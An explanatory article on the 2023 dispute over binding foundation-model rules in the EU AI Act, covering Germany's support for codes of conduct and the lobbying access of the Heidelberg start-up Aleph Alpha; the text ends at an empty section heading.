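# Aleph Alpha and Germany's opposition to foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act (2023)

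## What was the EU negotiating in 2023, and what was Aleph Alpha?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, both had to pass it, and by the autumn of 2023 they were close to a deal. In November, Germany, France and Italy asked the other governments to drop the binding rules planned for foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, and to rely on codes of conduct instead. Critics accused the German government of acting for Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that built such models.

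### A law about uses, and models without one

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by the risk they posed. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, like software that ranks job applicants. For some lower-risk uses it required only disclosure, so that people would know they were talking to a machine. It left other uses largely unregulated. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the final deal, the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. It gave this estimate in response to critics who feared that the EU would overregulate a young market.

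The design came from product safety law. It placed most duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market for a stated purpose, much as a manufacturer sells a machine. That purpose determined the system's risk class, which determined the provider's duties. A company that only supplied a component, such as a pre-trained model, had to cooperate with the provider and do little else. This was reasonable for the models the Commission had in mind at the time, which each did one job, such as sorting images. A firm that bought one for a high-risk use could ask the supplier for whatever it needed to know.

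A foundation model has no stated purpose. The same model can draft an advertisement, summarise a patient's file or rank job applicants, and the 2021 scheme has nothing to classify until somebody builds one of these applications. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared trying to regulate such models under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

The member states noticed the gap fairly early and disagreed about it. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) follows the drafts through successive Council presidencies. Slovenia's draft left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for an application that the law covered. France's draft instead put some of the high-risk duties on general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The Council's position,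 adopted on 6 December 2022 under the Czech presidency, kept the link to high-risk uses and left the Commission to fill in the details later. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that this position also had a rather large loophole, because a developer could escape the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT days before that vote, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people had used it. Parliament was moving more slowly and still had time to react.

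### From developer to application

In the text it adopted on 14 June 2023, the European Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The definition excluded simpler models that could not be adapted as widely.

Developing and using such a model usually involves several parties. A developer trains it, which takes large amounts of data and computing power. The developer then either publishes the model for others to download or, more often with commercial models, keeps it on its own servers and sells access through a programming interface (API). A second company, the "downstream" provider, builds a product on top of the model, such as a recruitment tool. An employer, the "deployer" in Parliament's text, buys the tool and uses it on applicants.

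Under the 2021 design, nearly all the duties in this chain fell on the second company, which did not choose the training data and may never have seen it. If the model is biased against women's CVs, the maker of the recruitment tool can test for the bias and perhaps reduce it, but cannot retrain the model. Parliament cited this lack of control, and the resulting imbalance of power, as its reason for placing duties on the developer as well. It also expected developers who sold access through an API to keep cooperating with their customers for as long as the service ran, unless they gave them what they needed to comply on their own.

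The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, made the same case in commercial terms. It argued that if the law placed no obligations on model developers, small firms and start-ups would have to fix flaws in the models they used, and some would be unable to. Both sides of the later dispute claimed to be protecting small European companies, but they had different companies in mind. Many European start-ups build on other people's models, while Aleph Alpha was one of the few that trained its own.

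### What Article 28b asked of developers

Parliament's answer was a new provision, Article 28b. It applied to every provider of a foundation model, with no exemption for small companies and none for models released free under an open-source licence. Before putting a model on the market, the provider had to:

- identify the risks that one could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, reduce them through design and testing, and document the risks that it could not remove;
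- use only datasets that it had under "appropriate data governance", which meant examining whether the sources were suitable and whether they were biased, and correcting for bias;
- bring the model to appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and check those levels through evaluations and extensive testing;
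- follow standards for saving energy, once such standards existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that downstream companies could meet their own duties, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

For two of these points, risk mitigation and testing, the text gave the involvement of independent experts as an example of an appropriate method, which is weaker than a requirement to hire an auditor.

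Providers of models for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, had three further duties. They had to disclose that a machine had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in their training data. Aleph Alpha's models generated text, so the company would have faced all of these duties.

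It is hard to say how heavy a burden this would have been. Parliament stressed that it was not declaring foundation models high-risk, and the duties above are shorter than those in the high-risk regime. But much of Article 28b depended on the word "appropriate" and on technical standards not yet written. In the explanatory part of its text, Parliament conceded that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development. A company reading the article in the summer of 2023 could not have reliably estimated the cost of complying, though it could see what kind of work would be required.

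The article still had broad political support. Parliament adopted its position on the whole Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

### The tiered approach of October 2023

The Council wanted to tie duties to high-risk uses of AI, while Parliament wanted them to apply to the model itself, whatever its use. Spain, which negotiated for the governments because it held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023, proposed a compromise in which duties would increase with a model's power and reach.

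The clearest short account of the Spanish plan comes from an interested party. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) is a statement that this association of AI companies issued on 24 October together with Aleph Alpha and two other firms. It describes three tiers:

| Tier | Who falls in it | How the plan would identify them |
|---|---|---|
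| 1 | all foundation models | no threshold |
| 2 | "very capable" foundation models | computing power, measured in floating point operations (the number of arithmetic steps) |
| 3 | general-purpose AI systems in wide use | number of registered business or private users |

In the first tier, a developer would document the model and its training, run standard evaluations, and report the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In the second, it would also have to let outside testers vetted by the EU red-team the model. In public debate, "tiered approach" soon came to mean a simpler scheme with two levels, light duties for everyone and strict ones for the most powerful models, and it has kept that meaning.

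The presidency also wanted a new office inside the Commission to enforce the rules. It suggested paying for the extra staff through levies on the very capable models and the widely used systems, in a note of 17 October that prepared the governments for the next round of talks (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023).

The tiered approach was a retreat for Parliament. Article 28b had put the same duties on every developer. Under the tiered approach, most developers would still have to do the paperwork and some testing, but the more demanding obligations would apply only to the top tier. According to Kohn and van Neerven, a draft that the presidency circulated on 5 November reserved registration in the EU database, systemic-risk assessment and auditing obligations for providers of the most powerful models, although Parliament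 had wanted registration and risk assessment from all. They add that the stricter tier would have fallen mainly on leading providers outside Europe. Parliament's negotiators could therefore feel that they had already made a compromise, and one that favoured European start-ups.

Parliament did hold out for putting the criteria for "most powerful" in the Act itself, so that it would have a say in them. The Council wanted the Commission to define the term in secondary legislation, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force.

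On 24 October the negotiators agreed on general guidance for the tiered approach, which is slightly less than the full agreement that accounts of the affair often report. In its note of 17 October, the presidency had put foundation models on a list of topics for political guidance, with no legal wording attached, rather than on its list of topics where it hoped for a provisional agreement on the 24th. IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, also reports that the negotiators agreed on how to classify high-risk applications but only on general guidance for the stronger foundation models. The governments had given at most early feedback and had not yet approved a text.

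### How a trilogue works, and who gains from a deadline

The meeting of 24 October was a trilogue, which The Parliament Magazine describes as an informal negotiation behind closed doors between Parliament, Council and Commission. The EU treaties do not provide for trilogues. They began in 1994, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021), and spread because Parliament had grown from an adviser into a lawmaker on an equal footing with the Council, so the two had to agree on a common text.

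Only a few people take part in the negotiations. Parliament sends the chair or a vice-chair of the responsible committee, the rapporteur (the member in charge of the file) and a "shadow" rapporteur from each political group that wants one. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. The country holding the presidency speaks for the Council, under a mandate from the member states' ambassadors, who meet as the Permanent Representatives Committee. It has to return to them whenever it wants to go beyond that mandate. Parliament and Council must then each approve the agreement by their own procedures.

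Large states have strong influence at this stage because the Council adopts a law of this kind by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35%. Germany, France and Italy together have a little under half of the population, so they needed only one more state, of any size, to stop the law. A presidency that sees such a group forming has reason to act before the vote.

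Negotiators were also under time pressure. Trilogues on the AI Act had taken place in June, July, early October and on 24 October, and the presidency had planned the fifth for 6 December. IAPP reported Tudorache as saying in November, "We look at the sixth of December as the last date." Belgium would take over the presidency in January 2024, and in June Europeans would elect a new Parliament, which would not be bound by its predecessor's bargains. Kohn and van Neerven put the real deadline for a deal at around February, to leave time for the formal steps.

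The three governments made their objections plain around 10 November, less than four weeks before the date that Parliament's negotiators were treating as final. They also said that they wanted an AI Act, but they preferred having no binding rules on foundation models to accepting the ones on the table, so the deadline put less pressure on them than on Parliament. Benifei spoke openly of an urge to reach agreement, now that the United States, Britain and the G7 countries were all presenting AI initiatives of their own.

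### The companies and the ministers

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. Its main product in 2023 was Luminous, a family of large language models, so it counted as a provider of foundation models under Article 28b. It was also Germany's best-known competitor to OpenAI. France had Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old, whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Both companies feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage to American and Chinese competitors. A coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the liberal FDP governed Germany. The most relevant ministers were Robert Habeck of the Greens, responsible for the economy, and Volker Wissing of the FDP, responsible for digital affairs.

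## What did Germany ask for in November 2023, and on what grounds?

On 30 October 2023, Robert Habeck met the French and Italian economy ministers, Bruno Le Maire and Adolfo Urso, in Rome for talks on industrial policy. They welcomed the planned AI Act but asked in a joint statement for an "innovation-friendly" approach, according to The Peninsula's *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023). They also warned against excessive regulation, and Habeck called "strategic coordination" vital in the face of international competition, according to Meta.mk's *Europeans to join forces to compete against US and China on AI*.

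Nine days later, the Bundestag's digital committee debated a motion by the Left party to class all foundation models as high-risk, which every other party opposed. The minutes, *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), show that the German government had taken a position on foundation models by then, because Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP thanked it for wanting to avoid overregulation. The coalition parties differed on what to do instead. Parsa Marvi of the Social Democrats backed the European Parliament's demand that developers disclose copyrighted training data. Tabea Rößner of the Greens wanted a "more flexible" solution than the Left's but supported the proposals of the Greens in the European Parliament.

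On 9 November, the dispute reached the Council's telecommunications working party, where officials from the member states prepare the governments' position. Several states, led by Germany, France and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives then ended a meeting with the Council's side two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), dates the deadlock to 10 November. Taylor Wessing calls the three governments' move a sudden U-turn, but the committee debate of 8 November suggests that Germany's shift, at least, was less sudden than it looked from Brussels.

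On 15 November, Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, told the same committee that the government wanted to separate the development of models from their application, and to regulate development only through transparency and some general information. She presented this as common ground with Parliament, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). But Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two chief negotiators, said that day that leaving foundation models out of the text and delegating the matter to a future AI body might break the deadlock, but that Parliament did not want this, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. On 18 November, the three governments circulated their joint non-paper.

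### The non-paper, step by step

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a paper of about two pages by the governments of Italy, France and Germany, supports the Act in general and its risk-based approach in particular. It proposes that the Act regulate "general purpose AI systems", meaning products that people can use for specific applications, rather than the models. The Act would then cover ChatGPT, a finished product, but not GPT-4, the model inside it.

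For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". It would work roughly like this:

1. Each developer draws up a model card for each of its foundation models and makes it available. The card has to explain how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters (a measure of a model's size), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security.
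2. An "AI governance body" could help to write guidelines and "could check" how developers apply the model cards.
3. Companies that notice a developer breaching the code can easily report it to this body, which should make any suspected violation public.
4. At first there are no sanctions. An observation period follows, whose length the governments left open.
5. If developers repeatedly breach the code's transparency requirements during that period, and others report the breaches and the developers still do not correct them, an analysis and an impact assessment follow.
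6. After that, "a sanction system could then be set up".

The last two steps depend on many conditions. Even if all of them were met, the EU would only then create a sanction system. That would presumably take new legislation, and the EU had already spent two and a half years on the current bill. The non-paper does not provide for fining the developers whose breaches had prompted the sanction system.

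The governments wanted the code to ensure transparency and protect models against abuse, but only breaches of the transparency requirements could lead to sanctions. A developer could publish an accurate model card reporting that testers had easily made the model produce dangerous output, and then release the model anyway without breaching those requirements. Article 28b, Parliament's proposal, would have required the developer to reduce the risk first.

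### What was "mandatory" about it?

The governments called defining model cards and making them available "the mandatory element of this self-regulation", but they did not explain where the obligation would come from. If the Act itself required model cards, the duty would be a legal one, though light. But the governments also pointed to Article 69 of the draft Act as a model, which dealt with voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that were not high-risk. They also cited the G7's Hiroshima process, which had just produced a voluntary code for AI developers.

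Journalists interpreted the proposal differently. Agence Europe reported that the three countries wanted no rules for foundation models in the law itself. Reuters, in Euronews' *EU AI Act*, described voluntary commitments that would bind any provider that signed them. Under that reading, a developer could avoid the duties by not signing, which is hard to reconcile with the governments' demand for a model card for every foundation model.

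Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and dismissed the plan as lofty principles that nobody outside the company would check. This criticism goes a little too far, because the non-paper provided for a body that could check the model cards, and publishing suspected violations could hurt a company that sells models to banks or public authorities. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, defended the proposal, saying that mandatory self-regulation did not mean an absence of rules and that companies, researchers and civil society could together write quite concrete ones, for instance on technical documentation or safety.

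Still, a company that did not care about its reputation would have had little to fear. In Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, gave the example of Twitter, which left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation when its new owner no longer liked it. "Mandatory" therefore most plausibly meant that developers would have to publish a document, whose contents they would largely define through their own best practices, with bad publicity as the only penalty for the time being.

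### Habeck and Wissing in Jena

The German government held its annual Digital Summit in Jena on 20 and 21 November, two days after the non-paper went out, and both responsible ministers defended the paper. In a podcast released on the first morning, Habeck warned that with too much regulation "we could end up with the best traffic regulations - but no traffic", according to a dpa report in the Qatar Tribune (2023). At the summit he compared AI to electricity, which can power electric chairs or medical devices. He added that Europe had to have the technology before it could commit that technology to social values, and that regulation should not be so restrictive that "in the end only Elon Musk remains", as Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI* reported.

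Volker Wissing had told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" if Europe wanted to be among the leaders in AI.

The two ministers agreed on the policy and differed mainly in their reasons for it. In their statements for the summit, published by the economy ministry (BMWK), Habeck spoke of technological sovereignty and of AI that was secure and benefited society, while Wissing spoke of competitiveness, prosperity and the best possible conditions for domestic companies. Habeck also seems to have been more worried about risks that come with the models themselves, whatever is built on them. According to one of his officials in the Bundestag minutes, he had raised open-source models at the British AI safety summit in early November because their openness is an advantage but can also give attackers a way in.

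Habeck's ministry and the justice ministry led on the AI Act, while Wissing's ministry handled the G7 process, so his officials had helped produce the G7 code that the non-paper held up as an example. One of those officials told the committee on 15 November that the government spoke "with one voice" on AI regulation.

### Does the risk lie in the application?

The governments' main argument in the non-paper was that AI's risks come from how people apply it, not from "the technology itself". The argument has some merit, because the harm a language model can do depends a lot on its use, and the Commission had built the Act on that idea. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, agreed that the law should focus on high-risk applications.

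On 28 November, a group of AI researchers objected in an open letter to the German government that some flaws are already in a model before anyone applies it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, they argued that only the developer knows the training data, the design of the safeguards and the likely weak points, so if the developer does not deal with a model's inherent risks, nobody will. *Protect the EU AI Act*, a paper by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, makes the same argument about biased training data.

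Hacker made the same point in economic terms, arguing that the law should put the duty on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, because fixing an error once at the source is cheaper than fixing it in a thousand applications. Sandra Wachter, who works on technology regulation at the University of Oxford, compared the government's approach to making every household filter water from a mountain spring contaminated with lead, while leaving the spring alone. She wanted duties at both levels. In Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), the transcript of a press briefing on 7 December, she also responded to the common industry argument that developers cannot foresee the risks of a model with so many possible uses. In her view, that would make it a high-risk technology by definition.

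Habeck's comparison with electricity does little to support the government's position, because power stations and grids also have to meet safety rules, regardless of what customers use the electricity for.

The government could reply that model cards would tell downstream companies about flaws, and that those companies could then choose a better model. The strength of this reply depends on how much choice they have. If several developers compete, one whose model card reveals flaws loses customers and has a reason to improve. Wil van der Aalst, a computer scientist at Aachen who supported the letter's case, feared that one language model would instead come to dominate as Google has in search, with a market share above 90%. A start-up that depends on the dominant model can read about its bias but can't correct it or easily switch to another model.

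Another criticism made in Jena was less well aimed. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the NGO AlgorithmWatch, pointed to a study of what AI chatbots had told people about the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria. "The systems spit out a lot of nonsense," he said, and concluded that self-regulation of the underlying technology would not be enough. But a chatbot is an application, and the three governments wanted to regulate applications. His example is a better argument against the light duties that the Commission's original scheme placed on ordinary chatbots.

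The governments' proposal is also hard to reconcile with their principle. They wanted developers to report on bias studies and red-teaming for each model, which makes sense only if some of the risks can be found by examining the model itself. So the two sides disagreed more about whether the law should force developers to do anything about models' risks than about whether those risks exist.

### Would untested rules have harmed innovation?

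The governments also opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, and they had a decent case on this point. Parliament itself had conceded that methods for auditing such models were still under development. DigitalEurope (2023), a European industry association, argued in a joint letter of 23 November that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". Europe also had few developers to lose. Reinhard Brandl of the opposition Christian Democrats told the Bundestag committee that 73% of large models were in the United States and 15% came from China.

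The governments gave no figures for how much the rules would have cost these developers. Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, which estimated that complying with rules like Parliament's would cost about 1% of an advanced model's development costs. Such a model cost around €60 million to develop, so compliance would have cost roughly €600,000. Hacker thought Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford this, especially as much of the work, such as red-teaming, was already good practice in the industry. The estimate is uncertain because the technical standards did not exist yet, and the share would probably be higher for a company with cheaper models, since part of the cost is fixed.

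The experts' letter warned, much as the Mozilla Foundation had, that exempting the models could also harm innovation, because smaller companies building on them would bear the liability risks and compliance costs. The German AI Association sided with the government on most points but shared this worry. It wrote that without proper documentation, downstream companies faced a liability risk they could not manage, and many might decide not to use the technology at all. Rößner had said in the committee on 8 November that only about 15% of companies used AI and that more legal certainty would probably encourage others to start.

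In Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), Secretary General Agnès Callamard called "innovation versus regulation" a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had used for years to avoid binding rules. This is fair as a general warning, but it does not settle whether these particular rules were ready. The better reply to the governments is probably that uncertainty about methods is a stronger reason to phase duties in or keep them simple than to have no enforceable duties, particularly when the alternative, a code without sanctions, had a poor record.

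### Would lighter rules have cost small providers their customers?

In their non-paper, the governments said they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models" but did not explain why. Their opposition is puzzling at first sight, since the tiered approach favoured European start-ups.

Reuters reported that the three governments feared customers would trust smaller European providers less, and buy less from them, if the rules bound only the large, mainly American ones. So they wanted the same rules to apply to everyone. The worry is reasonable in markets where buyers value certification, since a hospital or a ministry might well prefer a supplier that has passed the stricter tests.

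However, this argument is a weak case for self-regulation. If customers trust a provider more because it is subject to rules, they should trust it most when an authority enforces those rules, which favours something like Article 28b, which bound every developer. A small provider could also have voluntarily met the higher standard under a tiered law. The German AI Association also expected European developers to lose customers, but for the opposite reason, that their buyers would get too little documentation. It added that large developers could afford to promise customers compensation for legal claims, while small ones could not.

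A better objection to the two tiers was that they classified models by the computing power used to train them, which the association considered impractical and inflexible. Hacker, who wanted stricter rules, also had doubts about the threshold. The Spanish presidency had originally planned to set it at 10^26 floating point operations, which he thought would probably have missed even GPT-4.

### Standards bodies, and the last week of November

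By 26 November, Wissing was proposing that standards bodies regulate AI models, according to Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023). Christmann had already told the Bundestag committee on 8 November that some of the points under discussion were better suited to standardisation than to the Act, and the non-paper also mentioned further mandates for European standards.

In EU product law, legislators normally set the essential requirements, and standards bodies then work out the technical detail. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. Experts can update a standard faster than politicians can amend a law. But if the law contained no requirements for models, the standards bodies would have to decide what a safe model is, which is largely a political question. Wachter pointed out that these standards are written mainly by industry. Only two civil society organisations took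 part in the work on AI, and neither had a vote.

Meanwhile the Commission drafted a compromise that avoided the term "foundation models" but required the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Fortune (2023) described this as "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands. The Spanish presidency followed with its own proposal on 28 November. Some of those involved were already talking about finishing the negotiations under the Belgian presidency in 2024.

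Public pressure on the three governments grew over the same days. Euronews (2023) reported that Atomium, a European organisation for science and democracy, wrote to Olaf Scholz, Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni on 26 November to oppose self-regulation. The researchers who wrote to the German government two days later warned that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure". On 30 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Germany's data protection authorities also wanted binding rules for foundation models. In its statement, published the same day, the German AI Association still opposed the two tiers but now asked for a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for developers. It also supported the spirit of the latest compromise, under which developers would have duties to the companies that built on their models.

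## What did Aleph Alpha lobby for, and did it sway the government?

Aleph Alpha publicly objected to the planned rules almost half a year before the three governments did. The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, three weeks before the European Parliament adopted Article 28b. Jonas Andrulis, the company's chief executive, answered four of the committee's questions in a written statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, and discussed the draft article in some detail.

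### What Andrulis told the Bundestag

Andrulis complained mainly about cost. He asked how a small company could identify and reduce all the risks listed in Article 28b. He said it would need expertise in everything from constitutional law to environmental protection, and nobody could say what that would cost. He had similar objections to the requirements for technical documentation and instructions, a public summary of copyrighted training data, and model testing with the help of independent experts. He also wanted to keep data protection, copyright and climate protection out of AI law because he thought they belonged in other laws.

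That covers most of the article, though he did not single out registration in the EU database or the duty to disclose AI-generated content. He probably overstated the burden of the independent experts, since the draft did not strictly require them. His point about vague legal terms was better. He wrote that customers were already anticipating the rules in contract negotiations, so the uncertainty was costing the company money before the law existed.

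He did support one kind of transparency. He argued that companies using generative AI, above all in high-risk areas, had to be able to take responsibility for it, so they needed to know the developer's methods and to understand and control the environment in which the model ran. He thought responsible use was hardly possible if nobody could trace how a result came about, or if the customer could not run the model on its own infrastructure. Aleph Alpha (2023) advertised both features in its press release of 6 November, which listed "unique explainability" and support for running its models on customers' premises. Such a rule would have been harder on competitors that only sold access through an API.

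Andrulis was also unsurprised that very well-funded companies from outside Europe were calling for strong regulation. He argued that they could meet the state's demands with "armies of lawyers" and fight over them in court, while start-ups could not. His economic argument is sound, because a fixed cost weighs more on a small company, but his account of how the large companies behaved is at best half right. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, says that they began a large-scale lobbying offensive after Parliament's vote in June 2023, and that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all came to Europe to meet leading politicians. However, a company can welcome regulation in general and still fight particular duties.

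### How closely does the non-paper match?

LobbyControl, a German campaign group, later obtained some of Aleph Alpha's lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which worked with LobbyControl, the company insisted in the papers that the law should regulate only the application of AI models, not the models themselves. This position goes further than the May statement, in which Andrulis criticised individual duties, and is also the central idea of the non-paper.

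On other points the match between the May statement and the non-paper is uneven:

| Issue | Andrulis, May 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of regulation | responsible and safe use of models | rules for general-purpose AI systems, not for models |
| Reducing risks before release | too costly for a small company | no such duty |
| Documentation | against extensive duties, for openness towards business users | a model card for every model |
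| Copyright | a matter for other laws | no mention |
| Legal terms | too many undefined ones | definitions should be "clear and precise" |
| Technical standards | part of the uncertainty, because they would fill gaps in the law only later | a useful tool |
| Running models on the customer's own infrastructure | necessary for responsible use | no mention |
| Codes of conduct | no mention | the main instrument |
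| Two tiers | no mention | opposed |

The May statement and the non-paper both called for lighter duties on developers, and both would have freed Aleph Alpha from the most expensive parts of Article 28b. Both also favored regulating applications, but this is weak evidence that the government took the principle from the company. The Commission had built the whole Act on it in 2021, when few politicians had heard of Aleph Alpha. It would be stronger evidence if a detail peculiar to the company had reappeared in the non-paper. The most distinctive detail in the May statement, the customer's own infrastructure, is not there. The non-paper proposed model cards and a code whose breach would at first have no consequences, but Andrulis asked for neither in May. The later lobby papers may have contained such requests, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports only the general demand.

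### Twelve meetings and a third of a job

The evidence on access is much stronger. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The company had only about 60 employees. In August the government also invited Andrulis to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg, where he met all the ministers.

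Aleph Alpha declared comparatively little spending on lobbying. Its entry in the official register of those who lobby the Bundestag and the federal government (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) lists costs of between €30,001 and €40,000 for 2023 and work equal to 0.35 of a full-time post. These are the company's own figures, and they do not cover lobbying in Brussels or the work of Bitkom and the German AI Association, the two industry associations to which it belonged.

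Aleph Alpha joined the lobby register only on 17 August 2023, after the start of the period for which the campaigners counted its meetings. Its first entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), put the number of employees engaged in lobbying at 51 to 60, which was nearly its whole workforce and almost certainly a mistake. The topics listed included the AI Act, together with the government's AI strategy, and support for start-ups, so the 12 meetings were not necessarily all about the Act.

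Aleph Alpha had many meetings despite its small budget, which suggests that it did not have to push very hard. Ministers wanted to meet it. In April 2023, economy ministry officials recommended a round table on large AI models with ten companies from the DAX, Germany's main share index, and a few start-ups, including Aleph Alpha. In the same memo, BMWK's *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), they advised making the ministry's commitment to AI "visible", given the extensive media coverage. Ludwig Ensthaler, the company's first investor, similarly said of the mood after ChatGPT that "that attention needed a target, and Aleph Alpha was it", as quoted in Bergen's *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (2024).

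### Half a billion dollars, less than a quarter of it equity

On 6 November 2023, three days before Germany, France and Italy blocked the talks in the Council's working party, Aleph Alpha announced it had raised more than $500 million. The investors included Bosch, the software company SAP and the Schwarz Group, owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Habeck appeared beside Andrulis at the press conference and called "our own sovereignty in the AI sector" extremely important. He added that Europe would not have won much if it had "the best regulation but no European companies", according to The Next Web's *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes* (2023).

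The sum was less impressive than it sounded. In July 2024 the company gave the total as €470 million and broke it down, according to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024):

- €110 million was equity, money that investors pay for a share in the company;
- €300 million was research funding for a new subsidiary;
- €60 million was commitments to place orders.

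Bergen describes the research money as a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which the owner of the Schwarz Group set up. The original press release mentioned research funding and pre-purchased licences but gave no amounts. Aleph Alpha's sales in 2023 were just under €1 million, against a forecast of €5.9 million.

Still, the funding round weakened one of Andrulis's arguments. In May he had put Aleph Alpha's capital at €28 million, about a thousandth of OpenAI's, and had described the cost of compliance as a heavy burden for a company of that size. Philipp Hacker roughly estimated that complying with rules like Parliament's would cost €600,000 for an advanced model, which was about half a percent of the new equity alone. Aleph Alpha was still very small next to OpenAI, but by the time the governments wrote their non-paper, it could probably have paid for the documentation and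 testing.

Habeck's remark is also the clearest sign that the government saw Aleph Alpha as an emerging national champion, a domestic company that a government favours so that it can compete with foreign rivals. The government gave it attention, and possibly lighter regulation, but not much money. The company declared that it had received no public grants above €10,000 in 2023.

### The capture charge

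Critics alleged regulatory capture, in which policy serves the regulated industry instead of the public, as early as November 2023. That month the law firm Taylor Wessing wrote that the three governments had made their U-turn "under pressure from national AI companies", and Jascha Bareis used similar words in Verfassungsblog on 5 December.

The fullest version of the claim that Aleph Alpha swayed the government came in March 2024, in a joint press release by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), LobbyControl and their French counterpart, Observatoire des Multinationales. Felix Duffy of LobbyControl said that the German government had "willingly opened its doors" to Aleph Alpha, and that this access to decision-makers "led to a watering down of the rules". The campaigners documented the access well, but they inferred its effect on the government from the similarity between the company's demand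 and the government's position.

They also argued that the start-ups had served the interests of American technology companies. Freeing all foundation models from binding rules would have helped Google and OpenAI at least as much as Aleph Alpha, and ministers could more easily support a plea from a small European company. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the Act thought Microsoft, Google and others had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Bertuzzi (2024) later established in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for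 Microsoft.

There is no comparable evidence about Aleph Alpha. It reportedly turned down financing from the American chip maker Intel, and Andrulis said he preferred investors who did not require the company to buy computing power from them. In January 2024 he warned that large technology companies could dominate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). Aleph Alpha's position on foundation models suited Big Tech, but the company had its own reasons for holding it.

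Aleph Alpha came closest to replying in a statement on 12 December 2023, writing that it had "always advocated a moderate regulatory approach" (Aleph Alpha, 2023). That fits parts of the May statement better than it fits a demand to leave models unregulated, but it does not address the question of access. A direct reply from either ministry is hard to find. Habeck and Wissing defended the policy on its merits, and Habeck had always been open about wanting European AI companies to succeed. He could argue that favouring a domestic provider was industrial policy rather than capture, because having one served the public. That argument depends on the benefits of such a company outweighing the risks that Article 28b was meant to reduce, and the government never published a comparison of the two.

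### Other reasons for the same policy

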